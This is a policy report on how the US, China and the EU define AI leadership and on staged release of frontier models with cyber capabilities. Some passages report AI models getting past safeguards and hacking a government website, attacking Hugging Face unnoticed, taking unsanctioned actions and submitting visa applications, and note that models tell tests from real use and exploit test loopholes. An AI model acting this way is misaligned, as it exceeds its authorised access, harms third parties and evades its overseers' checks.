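# AI leadership: how governments define it, and whether safety and rapid release are compatible

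## What leading in AI and releasing a model mean

AI leadership is a country's claim to be ahead of others in artificial intelligence. Governments differ over what a country has to be ahead in, and the difference matters most when a company must decide what to do with a powerful new model. A company whose latest model finds software flaws better than most human experts can could release it to everyone now, or hold it back while staff test it further and build protections against misuse. It could also give the model first to the people who defend banks, hospitals and widely used software, and release it to the public some months later. An official who thinks leadership means having the best product on the market will see any delay as a setback, while one who also counts well-defended networks may want those defenders to have the model first.

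### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write text, produce computer code, interpret images and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped shape, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That cost keeps the number of developers small. The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which are American. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai build large models in China, and Mistral AI does so in France.

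What counts as "at or near the highest capability" changes as models improve, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold. Most use computing power, according to the Washington think tank Third Way. The California Department of Technology says the state's statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later rounds of refinement. The strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, says thresholds are difficult to set because a definition that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models, while one that is too narrow misses risky ones.

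Counting operations is also a poor guide to what a model can do, because it measures only what went into the model. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the computation. Such a model could fall below the legal threshold and still be very capable. The US federal government has tried a test based on capability instead. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot check what the threshold is.

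### The steps from training to open weights

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which encode what the model has learned. Anyone who has this file can run the model, so what a developer can undo depends largely on who has it.

During training, only the developer has the model. Bengio and colleagues report that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that the developer then refines the model for particular uses. The developer can stop at any point, retrain the model or delete it, but it cannot recall a stolen copy. For that reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it manages severe risks, includes encryption and strict access controls for unreleased weights.

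The next stage is internal use, in which employees work with the model, often on code and experiments, before any customer sees it. OpenAI may approve this once it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It can withdraw the model from its staff at any time, but it cannot always undo what the model has already done. Many frontier models now run as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser and can affect the outside world well before release. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an agency report from October 2026, mentions an OpenAI model that got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Britain's AI Security Institute has disclosed an incident of its own, in which agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

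A lab may then give access to trusted partners, organisations that it or a government has chosen to receive the model before general release. This is one form of staged release. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names banks such as JPMorgan Chase and security firms such as CrowdStrike among those joining the company's access programme for defenders. The lab can close partners' accounts as long as they use the model on its servers, but they keep what they have learned, including any flaw they have found and not yet reported.

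General release makes a model available to the public through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, add filters, replace the model or switch it off. A government can also force the developer to switch it off. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites the Trump administration's decision to make Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. But a suspension cannot stop a rival who has already collected enough of the model's outputs to distil a copy.

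The last step is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Researchers and businesses gain a lot from this because they can study the model closely and build on it without permission. But users can also remove the safeguards more easily, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Developers also have strategic reasons to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy, presents Mistral's commitment to open models as part of France's pursuit of sovereignty in AI. The same study describes how OpenAI promised to test a planned open-weight model against its own risk rules and then delayed it, citing safety concerns. A delay matters more at this step than at any earlier one because the developer can't recall the model once the weights are published.

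Labs can skip some of these steps or take them in a different order. A company that publishes a model's weights on launch day gives up the period in which it could have changed its mind about releasing them.

### Three meanings of "rapid release"

People who argue about rapid release may be talking about how soon after training a model is released, how little the developer tested it, or how many people get access. These often go together, but they don't have to.

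A long gap between finishing a model and releasing it doesn't prove that a lab was careful. A lab might hold a finished model for half a year because it lacks the chips to serve customers, and learn nothing about the model's dangers in that time. Another lab, with a large testing team that starts work during training, could examine a model thoroughly and release it within weeks. Dangerous capabilities can also go unnoticed despite testing, Bengio and colleagues warn, because models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users with better tools and techniques may later get more out of it.

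How widely a lab releases a model is also separate from how soon it does so. A lab could give a model to only twenty security firms on the day training ends, or it could test the model for a year and then publish the weights for anyone to download.

Two people can therefore seem to disagree about rapid release when they do not. If one wants hospitals and software maintainers to have a new model within days, and the other objects to selling an under-tested model to the whole world, a lab could satisfy both. Two people who both call for caution can also want different things, such as a fixed waiting period or a permanent limit on who may use the model. Policies also differ in whether they mainly affect timing or access. A government review before release mainly lengthens the gap and leaves time for testing, while vetting users narrows access and may not delay the first users at all.

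### Why cyber capability is dual-use

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and hostile uses. The term is common in export controls, and the Congressional Research Service compares advanced AI with the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and dual-use goods. President Biden's 2023 order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model", and the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses that definition as a forerunner of today's definitions of frontier models.

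In software security the two uses overlap almost completely. Someone notices an error in a program's code, works out whether an outsider could trigger it, and writes an exploit, a piece of code that uses the error to break in. A maintainer wants to see the exploit because it proves that the error is serious and should be fixed first, while a criminal wants to use it in an attack. The work is the same until its author either reports the flaw or uses it. A model that refuses all such work is safer in criminal hands but much less useful to the maintainer.

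OpenAI's scale for cyber risk reflects this. At the lowest tier, a model offers help equivalent to public sources or assists with attacks that use known methods. At the middle tier, it removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. At the top tier, a model with the right tools can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI wrote the scale to describe danger, but a defender trying to find every hole in a power company's network would also want a model at the top tier.

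A case from October 2026 shows how closely the two uses can follow each other. The security firm Wiz used models from OpenAI and Google to help find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of the world's websites. Another firm, Calif, found the same flaws separately in an audit that OpenAI paid for, and both discoveries are described in Yeni Şafak's *AI exposes critical PHP flaws, sparking global website shutdowns*. The flaws were more than a decade old. The PHP project published a fix on 21 October, and governments and companies around the world took sites offline, according to Scribner (2026) in *Black October*. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*.

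The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on reporting by WIRED and the Guardian, says that people had known about some of the underlying weaknesses since 2024 but left them alone because they seemed too complex to exploit. Sagi Tzadik, a Wiz researcher, said that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one." The known weaknesses became an emergency when defenders used AI tools on them.

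The head of Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, said it saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes afterward, and millions later. The PHP Foundation knew of no successful break-in, but Amazon's security team said that attackers were broadly exploiting the flaw. A published fix protects only those who install it, and anyone can use it to find the flaw. Steve Kerrison, a cybersecurity lecturer at James Cook University, warned that smaller sites might remain exposed for months.

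### The two government testing bodies

Two public bodies come up often in disputes about release. The US one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name in June 2025, complaining in a department statement that national security had too long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation.

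CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for dangers that evaluators can demonstrate, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It tests models before and after release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. It also assesses Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it can examine without their makers' help because they are open-weight.

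The centre has since changed its name again, and its current web page is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though most of its published assessments carry the older abbreviation. The change follows Trump's order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Researchers normally reserve "super intelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses people at everything, but in the order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, it has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence", at least until officials propose a new definition.

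The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. It too tests leading models before and after launch, and it has a wider research programme on how well safeguards hold up, whether models behave as their developers intend, and how people can keep control of models that do not. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026 the government moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. In October ministers promised a further £120 million.

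Both bodies rely on companies' cooperation to see a closed model before its public release. They sometimes work together, as they did on the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI.

### What a country can lead in

Companies make most release decisions, but governments claim the leadership, and there are at least seven things they may have in mind.

| Leading in | What the claim means | One possible measure |
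|---|---|---|
| Best model | A company in the country has the most capable model | Scores on a shared set of difficult tasks |
| Compute | The country has the most computing power for training and running models | Electrical capacity of its AI data centres |
| Investment | More money goes into AI there than elsewhere | Private investment in AI companies per year |
| Adoption | People, firms and public services use AI widely | Share of the population that uses AI |
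| Exports and standards | Other countries buy its systems and follow its technical rules | Its companies' share of AI use abroad |
| Safety practice | Its developers find and limit dangers better than others do | Share of frontier models that outsiders test before release |
| Defence | Its networks hold up against attackers who use AI | Time that operators take to install a critical fix |

The same decision can help a country on one row and hurt it on another. If its best lab publishes the weights of a new model, foreign firms may build on that model and spread the country's technology, but competitors also get the model for free. If the lab gives the model only to defenders for three months, the country's networks may become safer, but its ordinary businesses can't use the model during that time. Some rows are also much easier to measure than others. Anyone can count data centres or compare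 test scores, but the evidence that a network is well defended is mostly failed attacks, which operators seldom publish.

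## How the United States defines AI leadership

The White House has issued at least nine texts on AI and American leadership since 2019, and most rows of the table above appear in at least one of them. Six are executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies that the next president can revoke in a day. An executive order usually opens with a purpose clause, which creates no duties by itself but explains why the president is acting. That makes it the best place to find what he means by leadership.

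### Research first, then safeguards: 2019 to 2024

In February 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It declared the United States the world leader in AI research, development and deployment, and made it policy to keep the country's "scientific, technological, and economic leadership position". The order relied mostly on science policy. Agencies had to consider AI a priority in their research budgets and fellowships, and look for ways to open federal data and computers to researchers. The order defined "artificial intelligence" as the full extent of federal investment in AI.

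Trump described the rivals as "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" without naming any. He was worried that they would acquire American technology. He gave officials 120 days to produce a plan to protect the US advantage and allowed them to classify it.

The 2019 order treats safety as a means to wider use of AI. Trump wanted agencies to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment" of AI so that new industries could form and existing ones could adopt it. He also wanted the public to trust AI, because Americans would otherwise miss some of its benefits. By this reasoning, a rule helps the country lead if it makes people more willing to use AI, but not if it merely slows developers down. The order does not address models that are dangerous because they are so capable.

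President Biden widened the definition in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The first of its eight principles is that AI must be safe and secure, which for Biden meant testing systems and reducing their risks before people use them. The last concerns leadership, which "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes". Biden wrote that a leading country also pioneers the safeguards that responsible use requires and promotes them in the rest of the world.

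Under Biden's definition, an American lab that invents a better test for dangerous capabilities adds to the country's lead even if the test delays a product. Biden also kept the older meanings of leadership. He wanted to attract and keep the world's AI talent, help small developers compete, and address risks "without unduly reducing" the benefits. In his passage on leadership, he said the United States should promote safety principles with competitor nations. He gave no way to measure a lead in safeguards, and no rule for when a safeguard reduces the country's technological lead.

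Biden's order also called for a memorandum on national security, and a year later he signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024). The first of its three main objectives is American leadership in safe, secure and trustworthy AI, as Castro (2024) notes in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*. He took the memorandum as proof that the administration feared losing a global race. The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* highlights another aim, which was to keep the country at the head of efforts to reach international agreement on governing AI, after summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

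By late 2024, the official US position was that the country was in an AI race and that safety was part of winning it. The government had little need to test that position then, because no president had yet had to deal with a frontier model with cyber capabilities like those of 2026.

### "Dominance": 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump had used the same two verbs in 2019, but about the country's scientific, technological and economic position in AI research and deployment. "Dominance" is a stronger word, because only one country can dominate a field, while several can lead in different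 parts of it. It is also vaguer, because Trump did not specify what the United States should dominate in.

No foreign rival appears in the order. The barriers in its title are earlier American policies, and Trump's only requirement for AI systems themselves was that they be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" occurs once, in the name of the order he had just revoked. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might conflict with the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. A safety measure could survive if officials judged that it did not conflict, and the government's testing body did survive, under a new name. Biden had counted safety work as part of leadership, but it now had to be consistent with the goal of American dominance.

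The order also gave the advisers 180 days to write a plan, and the White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, AI infrastructure such as data centres and the power to run them, and international diplomacy and security. It makes "dominance" somewhat more concrete, since a country can count its data centres and exports. The rivalry with China is also more explicit, as one of the plan's aims is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan brings back safety in a narrow form, as government testing of frontier models for national security risks. A year later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summed up the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead".

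In December 2025, Trump sharpened his argument against regulation by turning to state laws in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the advance copy posted for the Federal Register (2025), he described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argued that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. He objected that fifty different state regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states require ideological bias, citing a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". His objection to fifty regimes also applies to state safety laws such as California's statute on frontier models.

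### The purpose clause of Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding unknown software flaws that only trusted partners could have it. Trump responded to the cybersecurity risk on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The first sentence of its purpose clause says that the United States leads the world in AI because of the industry's talent and innovation and because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

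Trump's earlier texts make the second reason hard to accept as it stands. In 2019 he called the United States the world leader, and in January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, he wrote that it had "long been at the forefront". A lead that lasted through Biden's term can't be due to the removal of Biden's rules. Heavier regulation might have ended that lead by 2026, but the clause contains no evidence either way.

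In the order's next paragraph, Trump conceded that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and promised to work with industry so that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly" against threats. He then committed the government to a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance". In January 2025, national security had been one of the expected benefits of dominance. Now, strengthening the country's defenses was also a way to increase its dominance. By this reasoning, an agency that helps a rural hospital or a community bank fix its security holes (the order names both) also advances American leadership. The Congressional Research Service similarly describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

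Security in this sense is much narrower than what Biden meant by safety, a word that does not appear in the order. The policy is to harden government and private systems against outside threats, keep adversaries from stealing American inventions, and continue building advanced capabilities. Another section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The danger in these provisions comes from hostile people, and the order barely addresses models that do damage on their own. Such a case occurred within weeks. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* recounts that OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a repository for AI software, without the company's researchers noticing.

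The phrase "most secure technology is deployed rapidly" can also support either an official who wants a few weeks of restricted access or a company that wants to launch. The order's operative sections favour the company. They set up a voluntary process for giving the government and trusted partners early access to a model, and they rule out reading the order as authority for a licence or any other compulsory permission to release one.

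### A new name and a missing definition

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, renamed AI "super intelligence" in federal documents. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces it in full. The order's purpose clause covers only capability, with Trump writing that America "is once again pushing the technological frontier forward" and that today's systems make possible what used to be impossible in science and medicine. The order names no rival and does not mention safety or security.

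Public opinion seems to have been one motive for renaming AI "super intelligence". The Hindustan Times presents the change as a response to hostility over electricity prices and jobs, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* quotes Trump's explanation that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful." The new name may not catch on. In another poll, cited in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), 53 per cent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

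Trump's executive order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" that reflects the capabilities Trump had praised. In the meantime, the statutory definition of AI applies. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which includes spam filters as well as frontier models. Kratsios had to assess whether the new definition should modify, extend or replace the old one. A replacement that covered only very capable systems would change the reach of every statute that uses the term. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* cites, as a clue to his thinking, a speech he gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September, in which he argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation.

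The deadline was 28 November. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition. The law firm advised companies that very little would change for now. Trump posted on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who still uses the old term "THE ENEMY", but the order imposes no duty on private parties and carries no penalty.

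### The White House Accord

Trump signed a second document on 29 September, together with the heads or founders of six companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It is one page long and has the title *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
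- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what does not;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the teams and the auditors and receives their reports.

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the Accord's text, in which the signatories say they believe that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The Accord thus leaves safety to the companies, while the orders make leadership the government's responsibility. The Accord's controls are also supposed to catch a model that misbehaves without any criminal behind it, a risk that Order 14409 had left out.

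Nobody can enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding" and a form of self-policing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out that Biden also brokered voluntary safety commitments, in July and September 2023, when the models were far weaker. The firm sees an antitrust risk in the promise to meet regularly and set standards, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

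Two months later, on 3 December, administration officials met the six companies. A White House statement, which CNA reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), set two deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor in place, and to announce how it will set up controls over whether models enter other systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on board oversight, saying they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Outsiders can use these deadlines to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not to tell whether the auditor is any good or what happens to a model that fails.

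### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced an interagency task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work and ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

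The Force has 120 days to consult companies, infrastructure operators, consumer and public interest groups and religious organisations, and to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if they run from 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) uses the later start date.

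At that first meeting, the members agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the Accord. Michael will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). In the same week, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a "failure to take responsibility". Stan reports, citing Bloomberg, that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, and the Force has not announced any legal duty to report incidents.

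Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects the Force to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under government oversight. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates stockbrokers and which Clayton oversaw when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Nguyen says he thinks such a body could work if a national laboratory or a similar centre helps to decide what the companies measure, and if outsiders can object in public. He argues that nobody will trust the six companies if they define safety for themselves. He also expects the Force to ask whether any safety standard would weaken the United States against China. If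 he is right, the standards that American companies adopt will be judged on their competitive effects as well as their technical merits.

### The split in the administration and the new Congress

Trump's advisers had been fighting over these questions since Anthropic's warning in April. Bessent and Cairncross wanted stronger protections, according to a report in The Straits Times that cited people familiar with the deliberations. Kratsios and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, agreed with the industry that regulation would stifle innovation.

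Early drafts of Order 14409 would have required companies to share their models with the government before release. Sacks called Trump to stop a draft he found too restrictive, and in mid-May Trump dropped it, telling reporters that it "could have been a blocker". Trump signed the voluntary version in June. Vance also seems to have changed his position. Before the drafting, he had suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force companies to disclose information. By the day of the Accord, he was praising the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

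The government was at times stricter in practice than in its written policy. Within weeks of the June order, the Commerce Department briefly put export controls on Anthropic in a dispute over the safety of Mythos and a consumer version of it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in early July. Anthropic and OpenAI then treated the voluntary order as compulsory, according to The Straits Times' sources. Bessent has helped draft plans for a regulator modeled on the brokers' authority, in which companies would help set the standards. The plans were still drafts in September.

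President Trump has defined AI leadership more plainly in his remarks than in his orders. When asked on 10 September whether he worried that AI could lead to human extinction, he said he did not. He worried that the country would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to "win AI". He named China as the rival and put the American lead at "a year".

The Democratic win in the November 2026 midterm elections does not change the orders or the Accord, since none of them depended on a vote in Congress. It matters more for anything that does need a vote, such as Kratsios's definition and the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Crowell & Moring describe as containing many of the Accord's principles, including independent outside evaluation. Bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the Act's supporters would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. The last Democratic president counted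 safeguards as part of leadership, but it is unclear whether the new members will do the same. The issue is also not strictly partisan, since the summer's breaches provoked an outcry in both parties.

The table sets the nine texts side by side.

| Text | What counts as leading | Rival | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 (February 2019) | Research, development and deployment | Unnamed "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" | A means to public trust and wider use |
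| Order 14110 (October 2023) | Technological progress and pioneering safeguards | Unnamed competitors, who are also possible partners on safety | Part of leadership |
| National security memorandum (October 2024) | Safe and trustworthy AI, its use for national security, and international governance | Other countries in a global race, as Castro reads it | Part of leadership |
| Order 14179 (January 2025) | "Global AI dominance", without a definition | None | Absent; Biden's measures are possible obstacles |
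| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Innovation, infrastructure, diplomacy and security | China | A means to national security, through testing |
| Order 14365 (December 2025) | Winning a race for "supremacy" | Unnamed "adversaries" | State regulation in general is a cost |
| Order 14409 (June 2026) | Dominance, which well-defended networks strengthen | Unnamed "adversaries", and criminals | Absent as a word; security is a means |
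| Order 14434 (September 2026) | Pushing the frontier of capability | None | Absent |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Not its subject | None | Each company's own responsibility |

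## How China, the European Union and the United Kingdom define AI leadership

Trump and Biden disagreed about whether safeguards are part of leading in AI, but both wrote as presidents of the country with the strongest AI companies. China, the European Union and the United Kingdom start from other positions, and their plans differ from the American orders and from one another on what counts as leading, what safety is for, and who should be able to use or inspect the models.

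### China: use across the economy

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the country's best-known AI goal in its *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017). China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world in AI theory, technology and application by 2030. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written by analysts who translated the plan, highlights its promises to seek a "first-mover advantage" and make China "the world's primary AI innovation center". It describes much of the plan as vague and grandiose but also identifies real measures. The ambition resembles Trump's "dominance", except that the Chinese plan already gave application equal weight with theory and technology.

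Eight years later, the priority had shifted to using AI. In August 2025 the State Council published *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), commonly called AI Plus. It sets targets for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. It also aims for China to have fully entered the stage of a "smart society" by 2035. Officials are to bring AI into crop breeding, factory design, elder care, public tenders and many other areas.

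These targets are imprecise. The State Council did not say whether the 70 per cent refers to people, companies or devices, and its list of smart devices includes AI-equipped phones, cars and watches. China could therefore make much of the required progress as people replace their old phones. Still, the State Council set numerical targets for the use of AI and none for the quality of Chinese models. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post notes that the directive "stops short" of pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, although it also interprets the passages on basic research as a sign of larger ambitions.

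China states those ambitions more plainly in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which its legislature passed in March 2026. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge to use "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Researchers there noticed that Chinese policymakers were more confident than five years earlier, when they had mostly worried about falling too far behind the United States. The planners want to explore routes to "general AI", study whether to build very large computing clusters, and develop chips and software that China controls, according to the full translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

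China has not given up on having the best model, but its planners also want to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", which is the part of the programme they can most easily measure. None of the plan's 20 main indicators concerns the capability of AI models. The closest is the share of core digital industries in the economy, which planners expect to rise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent by 2030, though this is not a binding target.

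### China: global rules and open weights

China also wants a say in how other countries govern AI. It launched its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, days after the White House published its own plan. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats both the governance plan, which is aimed abroad, and AI Plus, which is mainly domestic, as continuations of the 2017 strategy. In AI Plus, the State Council calls AI "an international public good", supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing it, and promises to help poorer countries build their own capabilities.

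Under the new five-year plan, China will pursue this aim by promoting a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, building an AI platform for countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and setting up an international centre for AI applications. It will also encourage the countries involved to develop regulations, technical standards and ethical guidelines together. A Chinese policy on AI in manufacturing, available in English from CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, similarly combines the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem with a promise to contribute "Chinese solutions" to the development of AI.

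Open-weight models serve China's aims both at home and abroad. A Chinese manufacturer can adapt a published model to its own machines without asking the developer, which helps adoption at home. A health ministry in a poorer country can run the same model on its own computers, and once its engineers know Chinese tools, they have a practical reason to prefer technical standards that fit those tools. To encourage more open-source work, the State Council asks universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects and to count such contributions when assessing academic staff. A lab that publishes its weights loses some sales, but it supports a national strategy that depends on wide use of Chinese technology.

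Safety is harder to define because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translators have to choose between them. In the AI Plus section on this subject, the State Council raises concerns about opaque models, biased algorithms and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact). It wants officials to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, with controls that vary with the risk. The five-year plan adds algorithm registration, security assessments and risk management over a system's whole life. Its chapter on national security puts "political security" first, meaning the protection of state power, the country's institutions and its ideology. A Chinese security assessment may therefore cover what a chatbot says about politics as well as whether it helps someone build a weapon.

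In these documents, safety is mostly a way to keep mass adoption orderly. For instance, officials are to introduce AI into government "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion". This is closer to Trump's 2019 view of safety, as a means to wider use, than to Biden's. But China also tells other countries that it will help make AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", and a government that wants to write global rules needs some reputation for keeping AI under control.

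Open weights make that promise hard to keep, because Chinese regulators can order changes to a chatbot service in China but not to copies of a model that people run abroad. AI Plus contains no test for when a model is too dangerous to publish. If Chinese models become as good at breaking into computers as the American ones that worried US officials in 2026, the State Council will have to decide whether wide access is still worth the risk.

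### The European Union: trust as a selling point

The European Union began with a law, the AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024. The Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. In the preamble, the legislators said they also wanted the EU to be a global leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. They banned a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check its data, keep records and allow for human oversight.

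The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. The EU thus gives the public wide access to models in principle, and the European Commission, its executive, can legally demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

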